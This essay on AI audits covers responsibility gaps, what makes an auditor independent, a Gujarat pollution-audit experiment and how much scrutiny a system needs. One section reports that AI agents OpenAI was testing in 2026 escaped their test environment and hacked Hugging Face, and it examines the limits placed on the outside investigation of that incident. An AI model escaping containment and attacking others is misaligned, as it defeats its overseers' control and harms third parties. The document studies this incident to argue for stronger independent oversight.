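The second barrier is the habit of treating "bugs" as a natural hazard of software that nobody has to answer for. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, because every statistical model makes some errors. Experts distrust a model with a perfect score, since it has probably fitted its training data too closely and will do worse on new cases.

Another barrier is blaming the computer, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Cooper and colleagues describe a subtler version, in which engineers show that a tumour-detection system is 94% accurate and it performs that well in use. When it misclassifies a patient, the engineers can say that the error falls within the expected 6%. But people decided that 6% was acceptable, and they can be asked why. An auditor who certifies the error rate could make this excuse sound more respectable.

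The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products while disclaiming liability for them in the terms of service. Some vendors also cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors out. Matthias has come to emphasise corporate power, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

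### Four gaps

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias described only one of at least four gaps. His is the culpability gap, in which a harm occurs and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that if people can regularly escape blame this way, those people will have less reason to take care, and victims will be less likely to be compensated.

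In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain their own decisions to each other. For example, a doctor who uses an opaque diagnostic system may be unable to tell a patient what the diagnosis is based on. In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body. Officials who used to meet citizens and decide their cases have lost discretion to programmers and data analysts, many of whom work for private contractors. Some US states used contractors' software to allocate welfare benefits, and the contractors could not or would not explain its mistakes.

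The active responsibility gap arises before any harm occurs, when people who design or use a system do not realise they have a duty to prevent harm, or know it but lack the training or motivation to act on it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a manager at an IT company who sincerely believes that reducing her product's bad effects is not her job.

Many of the causes they list, such as outsourcing, secrecy and professional culture, have little to do with machine learning. This is mildly encouraging for audits, because a regulator or a contract can require a company to show an auditor its records, even if the auditor cannot make a neural network readable.

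### Whether there is really a gap

Matthias's second step concerns machines that learn while in use. If the triage developer stops the assistant from learning before selling it, the hospital installs the same version that the auditor tested, and the step as he stated it fails. A weaker form of the step still holds, because nobody can test every combination of symptoms and users often use systems in ways the developers did not anticipate.

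The third step is more doubtful, because Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge too quickly. Suppose the assistant makes a dangerous error in one of every 1,000 adult cases, and the hospital uses it for 10,000 adults a year. It would then make ten dangerous errors a year on average, and if the errors are independent, the chance of a year without any is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.00005. A developer that knows the error rate can be almost certain that some patients will get a wrong recommendation, even though it cannot predict which ones. That seems to be enough foresight to make the developer responsible for the decision to sell the assistant, though not necessarily to blame for it, since the assistant might still make fewer dangerous errors than the staff would without it.

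This reply traces responsibility back to an earlier decision, when somebody did have control. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* similarly argues that because developers of autonomous systems often cannot predict particular decisions, they have a duty to think even more carefully than other designers about what might go wrong. Uncertainty about a system can therefore be a reason for its developer to test it longer, restrict its use or not sell it.

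Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that some culpability gaps will remain, but deny that this is a new moral problem. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and we accept that nobody is to blame. They would require developers to make the risk of failure as low as technologically feasible, and to limit both the risk to each person and the total risk. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this argument nearly begs the question, because engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but people still disagree about what it means for AI. The same objection applies to audits, because auditors also lack an agreed standard for rigorous work.

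Llorca Albareda (2024), in *Uncovering the Gap*, argues that the AI responsibility gap reduces to one of two older problems, depending on whether the AI system is a responsible agent. If it is not, only the various people who contributed can be held responsible, which leads to the problem of many hands. If it is, the case is one of collective agency, the kind Pettit attributes to companies. On this view, AI mainly adds new things to be responsible for, such as huge datasets and training criteria, and makes the problem more widespread because there are so many systems.

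*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) objects to reducing responsibility gaps to the problem of many hands. It returns to the 1987 ferry disaster that Pettit used to argue for corporate responsibility. A crew member was asleep and had left the doors open, nobody checked them, and the designers had omitted a warning light. According to the chapter, several people were responsible, but it was hard to know who was responsible for what, and how much. In the gap that Matthias describes, even a good investigation would not find a responsible person, because there is none.

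Suppose instead that the hospital in the triage case uses the assistant only on adults, as the developer intended, and the assistant wrongly tells a man with an unusual heart condition that he can wait. No test had suggested this error, the overall error rate is low, and everyone has been careful and open about the risk. His case comes close to a real culpability gap. The child's case looks much more like the problem of many hands, because several parties could have prevented the harm through ordinary steps such as reading a report. Llorca Albareda's reduction seems right about the child's case but less convincing about the man's.

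### Responsibility without blame

Somebody may owe a person who was harmed something even if nobody is to blame for the harm. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, develops this idea by comparing software developers to parents. When a child angrily pours hot gravy over a cousin at dinner, we expect the parents to apologise and help clean up, even though they did not pour it. Parents who only scolded the child, as a stranger might, would have misunderstood part of what it means to be a parent.

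Goetze calls the underlying relation moral entanglement. It arises when it is unclear where a person's agency ends and something else's behaviour begins. Developers are entangled with a system because they chose its data and goals and decided when its training was complete. When the system causes harm, they should take on some of the duties of someone at fault, such as apologising, explaining what happened, compensating the victim and changing the system. A strong entanglement creates an obligation to do this, while a weak one creates only a reason that other considerations can outweigh.

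This account fits how many people feel about accidents, but it is vague about who must do how much. A data scientist, a sales manager and a hospital director might all be entangled with the same assistant, so Goetze's answer partly brings back the problem of many hands. It also has the odd implication that an independent auditor, who should do little to shape the system, is only weakly entangled with what it does. The auditor is still personally responsible for the quality of the audit, but the duty to apologise and repair the harm would fall mainly on the developer and the hospital.

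Goetze rejects strict liability (liability without fault) as an answer to the philosophical question, because it does not tell us how to judge the people who pay. That seems correct, but the family of an injured patient may care more about compensation. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for some harms by many hands, because it moves the cost of bad luck from the victims to whoever was best placed to prevent the harm.

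Some responsibility gaps may not need filling. John Danaher, a philosopher at the University of Galway, has argued that some may be welcome, because handing a tragic choice to a machine can spare people the burden of having made it. His argument is more persuasive when every option is terrible than when someone could have tested the software on children.

Da Silva (2024), in *When to fill responsibility gaps*, sets six conditions for filling one:

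- the circumstances threaten more than trivial harm;
- the gap is unavoidable, or there are reasons to permit it;
- someone can address the harm;
- addressing it would achieve a good connected with responsibility;
- there are reasons to call on a particular person to do so;
- there is no other way to achieve that good.

The man with the heart condition probably meets the first five if the good is compensation and the developer profits from the assistant. Whether he meets the last depends on where he lives. If a public fund already pays patients whom nobody wronged, there is less reason to make the developer pay. He might still want an explanation, which the fund cannot give him.

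### How an audit can narrow a gap

An audit can give developers and deployers knowledge they lacked. If an auditor tells the developer that its assistant often misjudges chest pain in women, the developer can no longer say it didn't know. If it keeps selling the assistant unchanged, it has made a choice it must defend. This addresses step 3 of Matthias's argument, because the developer already had control over the sale and now has more of the knowledge that responsibility requires.

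A good auditor also records who decided what. Thompson criticises the US commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for deliberately avoiding individual blame. Its report described failures in impersonal terms, such as information that "was not shared", so readers could not tell which offices had failed to share it and needed changing. An audit report that mentioned "insufficient testing" without naming the team that approved the tests would have the same problem. Naming the team need not lead to punishment, but it lets the company know where to make changes and a regulator know whom to question.

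Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, take record-keeping much further for systems in which several AI agents and machines pass instructions to each other. Ordinary debugging logs do not establish who wrote an entry or whether entries are missing, so after an accident every party can dispute them. In Audita, each agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it acted on, and the system stores them in a record that nobody can alter unnoticed. After a harm, the software looks for a smallest set of messages, *X*, whose change would have prevented it while another set, *W*, stayed as it was. Any agent with a message in *X* gets a degree of responsibility for the outcome of

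1 / (|*X*| + |*W*|),

where the bars mean the number of messages in each set. If an agent appears in several such sets, its highest score counts. If two agents each send a command that would have caused the accident alone, both commands have to change to prevent it, so each agent scores ½. The scores are not shares of blame and need not add up to one. In tests on groups of language models solving maths problems, this method cut errors in assigning responsibility to about a third of those of a standard method.

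The result also lists each party's duties and which of them it breached. A party is culpable only if its own conduct breached a registered duty. This is fair to anyone who followed the rules, but if nobody had registered a duty to check the triage assistant on children, the method could not have found anyone culpable for failing to do so. The method also misses anything outside the recorded channel, such as a phone call in which a salesperson assured the hospital that the assistant would be fine for children.

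### How an audit can widen a gap

Before the financial crisis that began in 2007, rating agencies assessed the securities banks wanted to sell, and the ratings helped the banks persuade investors that the securities were safe. Some of the agencies' analysts knew they were giving high ratings to nearly worthless securities. Thompson treats the agencies as one more group of hands in a crisis that already had very many possible culprits. The ratings gave investors an apparent reason not to look more closely, and the agencies' mistakes contributed significantly to the losses.

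An AI audit can also widen the responsibility gap when it excuses other people from more responsibility than the auditor takes on. A hospital with a certificate for its AI assistant may reasonably believe that somebody competent has checked it, whereas without a report it would know that nobody had done so on its behalf. This belief can excuse the hospital from making further checks. If the auditor then denies any duty to the hospital, or says that the fault was outside the audit's scope, the hospital's responsibility has shrunk and nobody else's has grown by as much.

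An audit can also make harm more likely if it replaces a check that was more likely to find the fault. In an invented example, the hospital's own trial would have a 50% chance of finding a given dangerous fault, and the auditor has a 70% chance. If both check independently, they miss the fault 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% of the time. If the hospital sees the certificate and cancels its trial, the chance of missing the fault rises to 30%, which is still lower than the 50% without an audit. But if the fault appears only in children and the auditor tests only adults, the audit has no chance of finding it. Cancelling the trial then raises the chance of missing the fault from 50% to 100%.

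Thompson would address the problem of many hands by giving particular people oversight as their only job, with precisely defined duties and no conflicting interests, so that everyone knows whom to blame if the oversight fails. An auditor with a vague assignment does not meet these conditions. Thompson admits that his solution involves more people. Cooper and colleagues recommend audits at each stage of development instead of a single check at the end, so that investigators can trace a harm to the stage where it began. This would produce better records, but it would also require more auditors, and someone would need to check that their assignments together covered the whole system.

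### The triage case, party by party

Here is what each party knew, controlled and owed before the assistant harmed the child:

| | Knew | Controlled | Owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The audit covered only adults | Whom it sold to, and whether the software accepted a child's age | A clear limit on use, and a safeguard or further tests before selling to a hospital that treats children |
| Auditor | It had tested only adults | How it tested, and where it put the warning | A sound test on adults, and a warning that readers would notice |
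| Regulator | Nothing about the limit, because it had not read the report | Whether to read the report and question the developer | Reading the report, if that was part of its job, and using what powers it had |
| Hospital | It would use the assistant on children | Which patients the assistant assessed | Evidence that the assistant was safe for children before using it on them |

The developer has the weakest excuse. It set the adults-only limit, so it cannot claim it did not know about it, and it cannot rely on the certificate because the auditor certified nothing about children. At most it can say that it expected the hospital to respect the limit, which would be a better defence if the limit had been prominent and the hospital had ignored it.

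The auditor probably met the terms of its contract. But if the first page read "no dangerous errors found" without mentioning adults, the auditor should have foreseen that a busy reader would draw the wrong conclusion.

The regulator can correctly say that other parties were closer to the patient, but that does not cancel any duty it had to read the report. If its only duty was to store reports, the legislature should not have let the public believe that someone was reading them.

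The hospital's responsibility depends on why it did not know about the limit. Philosophers disagree about when ignorance is blameworthy. Michael Zimmerman holds that ignorance is blameworthy only if it resulted from an earlier act that the person knew was wrong. George Sher thinks a person can be blameworthy without realising they were acting wrongly, if the ignorance came from their own beliefs and dispositions. Suppose the medical director never thought to ask whether the tests included children. On Zimmerman's view, she would be excused unless she had, for example, knowingly skipped a required check. On Sher's view, she could be blamed for failing to think of it. The dispute would matter less if the hospital had a rule requiring evidence for each group of patients, because she could then be at fault for knowingly breaking the rule or for not learning it.

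Without an audit, the developer might have assumed in good faith that its adult results applied to children, and the hospital might have run its own trial. The audit narrows the responsibility gap for the developer, which is harder to excuse because it had the limit in writing. But it may widen the gap for the hospital by making it less careful.

Several parties share the blame for the child's injury, so this is not a pure culpability gap. An audit can reduce such gaps by removing excuses based on ignorance, but it cannot find a culprit for an error that nobody could reasonably have prevented, like the one that harmed the man with the heart condition. It can do more for public accountability, because it gives a regulator or a court a checked account of what the developer did. After radiation accidents with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled treatment machine, the US Food and Drug Administration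 changed its reporting requirements for such equipment, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25*. The triage regulator already had a report but had nobody to read it.

An audit does less for moral accountability. The auditor can tell a doctor how often the assistant is wrong, but the doctor may still be unable to tell the parents why it said their child could wait. Active responsibility is even harder for an audit to establish, because people have to accept a duty and have the means to carry it out. An auditor could report that nobody has the job of checking whether the assistant works for children, but someone with authority over the developer or the hospital would still have to give a particular person that job, the time to do it, and the power to keep the assistant off the children's ward.

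## Who should audit, and what makes an auditor independent

The developer of an AI system usually knows it best, but also has the most to lose from a bad audit result. Many proposals for AI audits therefore have the developer supply the money and the evidence, while someone else judges whether the system is safe enough.

### The argument for outside judgement

The argument for this division starts from the premise that whoever exposes other people to a serious risk owes them evidence that the risk is acceptable. Patients don't choose the triage assistant that assesses them, and they can't test it. The developer chose to sell it, earns money from it and can produce evidence about it more cheaply than anyone else. The premise doesn't hold for every risk. Cyclists don't have to prove to their neighbours that they ride safely, partly because neighbours impose similar risks on each other. The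 premise is more plausible when one party creates a large risk that others have little chance to avoid, as with frontier AI.

Another premise is that nobody should judge their own case. In 1610 the English judge Edward Coke applied this old rule to London's College of Physicians, which had fined and jailed a doctor, Thomas Bonham, for practising without its licence. The College stood to receive half of such fines, so Coke held that it could not be both judge and party. John Locke justified the rule in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) by arguing that self-love makes people partial to themselves and their friends. The rule applies to honest people too, since engineers who have spent a year on a model may sincerely overrate it.

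If both premises are true, the developer has to provide the evidence, which means paying for the audit and giving the auditors access to its records, systems and offices. But the developer must not decide whether the evidence is good enough, and its duty to pay for the audit does not give it the right to choose the auditor.

The argument implies that developers should not audit themselves, but it leaves open who should. A hired firm wants repeat business, a competitor may want the developer to fail, and a government may want its own AI industry to succeed. Every possible auditor has some interest in the result, so the choice is between stronger and weaker conflicts of interest.

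One objection to outside auditors is that they know too little. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members are frontier developers, makes a mild version of this objection. Internal teams know their systems deeply, few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure work, and repeating a developer's tests may require a nearly identical version of the model, which is often hard to arrange. But the report also lists useful things that outsiders find, such as mistakes in how the developer ran a test, or a test of "bioweapons ability" that mostly measures textbook biology. Outsiders need enough expertise to ask about such problems and enough access to check the answers. This takes less expertise and access than building the model, just as a judge can decide a patent case without being able to build the invention.

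Buck suspects that outsiders should generate only a small part of the facts relevant to a risk assessment, and the company should report the rest. This fits the division of labour well, but it makes outsiders rely on the company's facts, so they should be able to choose a random sample to check.

A developer's objection that outside auditors lack access is weak, because the developer controls that access. Lack of expertise is a more serious objection, because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. An auditor can gain expertise by recruiting from those companies, but doing so makes it somewhat less independent of them.

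Developers still have a duty to make their systems safe when outsiders audit them. Another objection to outside auditors is that they relieve developers of this duty, and a developer that expects an auditor to catch mistakes may look less hard for them. But the auditor takes on only the duty to check the system. Negligence law has a similar idea, the non-delegable duty. An employer can hire a contractor to make a workplace safe, but is still legally responsible if the contractor does the job badly.

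The temptation would be smaller if the developer had to finish its own assessment and commit to a conclusion before the auditor starts work. The auditor would then judge that conclusion, and could report careless internal work as a failing even if the system turned out to be safe.

### Four candidates

Internal auditors can see what outsiders are unlikely to see, such as early versions of a model and arguments among the staff. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) proposed that a company's own auditors follow a system through development. They would define the audit's scope, map the people and processes involved, collect documents, test the system, and then weigh the results. Because they do this before release, they can prevent harm as well as record it. Raji and colleagues accept that such auditors may share the company's biases and interests.

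*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes reducing that problem by making internal auditors independent of senior management. They would report to the board of directors on whether the company's risk management works, and help outside auditors navigate the company. In the triage case, such an auditor could have told the board that the sales team was selling software tested on adults to a hospital that treats children. But the board is also part of the company, so although an internal auditor can be fairly independent of the team that wants to release a product, they can't be independent of the company that profits from it.

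**Hired outside firms** can compare clients and specialise in auditing. Their weakness is that the client can replace them. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a study of audit systems in other industries, notes that the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, for both auditing and consulting, and that Andersen feared losing a very lucrative client. A similar conflict could arise with large technology companies under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Very large online platforms appoint auditors to check their compliance with the law, and the big accounting firms are interested in this work. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) asks whether PwC or EY would think carefully before publishing a negative report on Meta's or Google's recommendation software if the same firm also audited the company's accounts.

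Public bodies don't depend on the companies they audit for business, and they can have legal power to demand evidence, but they may struggle to match the private sector's range of skills. As a compromise, a public body can appoint private auditors. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) compares this arrangement with others on independence, resources, competence and access. Public appointment reduces conflicts of interest and draws on more kinds of expertise, which is useful while methods are still changing, but it adds bureaucracy that can delay audits. A private auditor may also get less access than an official would, and may need security clearance to see sensitive evidence. The auditor still has a conflict of interest if it sells other services to the company it audits.

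**Researchers, journalists and affected people** choose their own questions, so they can find harms that other auditors' criteria omit. A parent could have exposed the triage assistant's main problem by asking whether anyone had tested it on children. *Who Audits the Auditors?* recommends directly involving the people a system is most likely to harm. These groups usually have little money and no right to see a developer's records, so they are better at finding problems than at showing that a system is safe.

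These candidates are mostly suited to different jobs. Internal auditors are best placed to catch faults early, and affected people know most about what happens in use. It seems that a public body, or a firm it appoints, should decide whether a frontier model is too dangerous to release, because the stakes are high and much of the evidence is secret. Two further questions are how a government might license such firms and whether insurers could check developers instead.

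### Who has a duty to take part

Being well suited to a job does not by itself create a duty to do it. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young offered a way to think about such duties in "Responsibility and Global Justice" (2006), an essay largely about sweatshops. She argued that someone who buys a shirt is not to blame for conditions in the factory that made it, but shares a responsibility to help change the system of ordinary transactions that produces those conditions, because the buyer takes part in it. Young calls this the social connection model. Under it, people are responsible for improving future conditions, and they can do so only by acting together.

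Since nobody can work on every injustice, Young gives four considerations for deciding what each person should do. Each applies to AI audits:

- **Power** is the ability to influence the process that causes harm. Developers have most of it, but a government department or a chain of hospitals also has some, because it can refuse to buy a system that nobody outside the developer has checked.
- **Privilege** means benefiting from the present arrangement. Investors in AI companies have it, and so does a hospital that saves on staff by using triage software. They can afford to give up part of the benefit to pay for checks.
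- **Interest** means having something to gain from change. Patients have the strongest interest in a sound audit, and Young thinks that people who suffer an injustice share responsibility for ending it.
- **Collective ability** belongs to people who are already organised, such as medical associations, trade unions, universities and patients' groups.

A duty to improve the software that harmed them may seem harsh on patients, but it is more reasonable if it is small, such as reporting bad experiences, and if wealthier parties bear the cost. A purchasing group for several hospitals has a much stronger duty because it has power and organisation. It could pay for one good audit that none of its members could afford alone.

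In her foreword to Young's *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected to setting blame aside in this way. She argued that someone who has a duty to help and does nothing deserves blame once the time to act has passed. Her objection seems right, and it applies well to audits. A hospital group that ignores repeated requests to have its software checked cannot keep describing its duty as a future one.

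Young's considerations need to be combined with the rule that no one should judge their own case, because power and privilege alone would give a frontier developer the strongest duty to take part in auditing its own model. The developer does have a strong duty, but only to pay for the audit, provide evidence and fix what the auditor finds.

### Five parts of independence

An auditor can be free of the developer's influence in some respects but not others, so it helps to ask separately who appoints the auditor, who pays, who sets the audit's scope, who controls access to evidence, and who decides what the auditor may publish.

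A developer that appoints its own auditor can choose a lenient one. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends that several auditors with different interests, none of them selected by the developer, examine a model before its full release. The conflict of interest may persist if all the candidates come from one small group. *Outsider Oversight* points out that a New York City proposal on hiring software called for an "independent auditor" without specifying how to select or vet one.

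At a minimum, an auditor's fee must not depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues add limits on selling other services to the audited company, public registers of conflicts of interest, and cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditors and developers. Long relationships are harder to regulate, because an auditor who returns every year understands the company better but may also become friendlier with its staff. Rotating auditors regularly loses some of that knowledge.

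An auditor can report honestly on the wrong question, so scope matters as much as honesty. The auditor in the triage case did good work, but only on adults. A precise scope makes an audit easier to do and its result clearer, but a developer that sets the scope can leave out whatever worries it. In METR (2025), a review of safety tests that OpenAI had run before releasing gpt-oss-120b, the reviewers describe their scope as intentionally narrow. OpenAI gave them guidelines on which recommendations would count as in scope, and they made 17.

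Buck asks whether an auditor with limited access should give a poor score to a developer that withholds evidence or make a best guess. If the auditor guesses, a developer that is doing worse than expected gains by staying silent. But assuming the worst lets the developer say that the auditor has no idea what is going on. AI Lab Watch, a project that rated developers, initially gave Google a poor security rating because Google had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible. Giving auditors a legal right to the evidence would avoid much of this difficulty.

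Whoever controls publication decides whether anyone else can use what the auditor learned. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR wrote that people should not consider it to have audited the early models GPT-4 and Claude. It had worked under a nondisclosure agreement, with no right to tell outsiders what it found, and had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. METR's 2025 review of gpt-oss-120b was also under a nondisclosure agreement, which required METR to submit its post to OpenAI for approval.

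When secrecy is justified, an auditor can publish a conclusion without revealing the facts behind it. Buck calls this "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean it as a criticism. Readers then have to take the auditor's word, so they have more reason to ask who chose the auditor and on what terms.

### The Gujarat experiment

Some of the best evidence on how appointment and pay affect audits comes from factories in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of the state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollution, and send a report to the plant and the regulator.

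No audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar firms that filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers had randomly placed 233 of them under new rules, while the other 240 continued under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

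- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors from a central pool at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
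- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took backcheck readings at a sample of plants under the old rules. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the backcheck readings were over it. About 73% of the auditors' figures fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the backcheck readings. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings.

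Under the new rules, that share fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They risked the most from a truthful report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit.

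Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms reported higher pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so the improvement did not come only from more honest firms joining the scheme. Auditors in Gujarat became much more truthful when their incentives changed, which is encouraging because earlier psychological research had suggested that auditors who are deeply involved in their clients' interests cannot remain impartial.

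Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot tell how much each one contributed, although other evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped. They argue that the parts depend on each other. If nobody checked auditors' work by repeating the measurements, a plant could undo the effect of higher official pay with a bribe. Checks alone would be weak if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. In January 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment of auditors and double-checking of their work, according to 3ie, an organisation that supported the study.

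AI audits differ from pollution audits in two ways. A second team can check a pollution audit by measuring the smoke from the same chimney a fortnight later, but much of an AI audit consists of judgements about whether evidence is sufficient. Random assignment also needs a pool of qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the study area in the first year, while few organisations can audit a frontier developer. A public body could still choose the auditor from those few.

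Backchecks seem easier to copy. A second team could repeat a random fifth of an auditor's tests on the same version of the model. If the auditor falsified ten results, and each had an independent 20% chance of being repeated, the second team would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of repeating at least one. The second team would need the same access as the first, and some results would differ by chance because a model can give different answers to the same question.

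### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate how the agents had behaved. The resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is unusually open about the terms of the investigation. This was an incident investigation, not a full audit, but the same five questions about independence apply.

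The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data. At first they had about 285 agent transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. By the third visit they had about 1,300, and they substantially revised their report. If they had stopped as planned, their conclusions would have rested on less than a quarter of the transcripts they eventually saw.

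METR took no fee, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted free credits for using OpenAI's models, worth an estimated $400,000. The investigators needed the credits because nobody could read so many long transcripts in six days, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Perrigo (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the investigators warned this reliance could weaken the investigation. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was involved in the incident. Although the credits did not enrich METR, they made it depend on the company under investigation for its main research tool.

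OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded earlier incidents during training, later intrusions into OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs. It also excluded the question of whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, which may be what outsiders most want to know.

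The investigators spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for more data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had closed to its own researchers as well.

OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of the work, but it could remove any other non-public information. It limited the published report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the private version had more than a hundred. It also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. In return, the investigators could publish a statement on whether the cuts mattered. They wrote that, apart from the cuts noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report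 (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of four companies, had included a similar statement.

METR needs good working relationships with developers, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. In a footnote, they write that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and agreeing to cuts, though they stand by their substantive claims. They deserve credit for disclosing this, and it gives readers reason to allow for some bias. But readers can't tell how much bias to allow for, because they don't know which sentences would have been different.

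Compared with the two sets of rules in Gujarat, the arrangement looks like this:

| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | METR at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The plant chose the auditor | The researchers assigned an auditor at random | OpenAI invited the investigators |
| Pay | The plant paid a negotiated fee | A central pool paid a fixed fee, later adjusted for accuracy | No fee, but about $400,000 in credits from OpenAI |
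| Scope | Regulations set it | Regulations set it | OpenAI set the dates, and both sides agreed the questions |
| Access | Three visits a year, arranged in advance | Three visits a year, arranged in advance | Six days on site, with data on request |
| Publication | Report to the plant and the regulator | Report to the plant and the regulator | Public report, from which OpenAI could remove non-public information |

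The Gujarat reform changed how auditors were appointed and paid, and added backchecks. It didn't need to change the audits' scope because regulations already specified what auditors had to measure. METR had largely dealt with the problem of fees, but it still depended on OpenAI for everything else. An auditor that takes no money can still have a strong reason to please a company that decides whether to grant it access again.

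Wijk and colleagues nevertheless call the exercise an excellent precedent, and they have a good case. OpenAI was under no evident obligation to let them in, it gave them more data when they asked, and the public learned a great deal. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found OpenAI's own report disappointing and short on reflection about the company's decisions and safety culture, and thought the outside report far more revealing. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report left out the specific instructions the company had given the agents. The outside investigators' list of questions included those instructions.

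Critics objected mainly to OpenAI's control over the terms. US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive in September that the company had dictated the terms and allowed data on only one week. This slightly overstates the limit, since the agreed period covered 18 days, but virtually all the transcripts came from the last seven. The letter also cites researchers who later found signs that the agents' activity was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged. Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had refused the investigators any information and called for mandatory independent audits.

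Two experts quoted by Common Dreams complained that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so at OpenAI's discretion. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and can work with outside experts such as METR.

The investigators produced a valuable report under terms that no regulator should accept as standard. Their findings are good evidence about what the agents did during the agreed period. But the investigators had agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards are now adequate, so the findings don't show that they are.

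One way to reduce the pressure on investigators is to use organisations that can survive without a developer's goodwill. Buck writes that Redwood is not very dependent on official relationships with AI companies, and that losing them would be "a bummer" but would not threaten its existence. This helps an organisation report candidly, but if companies stop giving it access, it will have much less information to report.

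Compulsory access would address the problem more directly. If the law required a developer to admit an investigator after a serious incident, and someone else chose the investigator, the developer could not respond to a blunt report by shutting out the next investigator. The developer could still cooperate slowly or withhold information, so the investigator would also need the power to demand specific records and the freedom to follow them beyond the dates the developer proposed.

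## How much oversight an AI system requires

Few AI systems need as close an examination as METR and Redwood Research gave OpenAI's agents, and there aren't enough skilled investigators to examine every system that closely. It is reasonable to give a system more scrutiny the more harm it could do, the harder that harm would be to reverse, and the less other people can check for themselves.

### Why scrutiny should be proportionate

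Suppose a system has a serious fault with probability *q*, and a proposed check would find the fault with probability *d*. Users would notice the fault in time with probability *r* even without the check. If nobody finds it, it causes harm worth *H*. Assuming that users and auditors notice faults independently, the check prevents on average

*q* × *d* × (1 − *r*) × *H*

of harm, and it is worth paying for if it costs less than that. With a 10% chance of a fault, a check that finds 60% of faults, users who would notice half of them, and £2 million of harm, the check is worth up to £60,000. Reversibility affects *H*, because a hospital can refund a patient it overcharged but may be unable to help one it wrongly sent home.

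Nobody knows *q* before the audit, since the audit is meant to find out whether the system has faults. A regulator can partly address this problem by requiring a modest check of every system, and a deeper one wherever the first finds something worrying. The problem is harder with frontier models, because their worst possible harms have no precedent and any figure for *q* or *H* is close to a guess. It seems better to err towards too much scrutiny when a harm would be permanent, since a legislature can relax an excessive audit rule later. But scrutiny can also hurt people. If the triage assistant makes fewer dangerous mistakes than tired staff do, each month of extra testing leaves some patients worse off.

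### What a person can supervise

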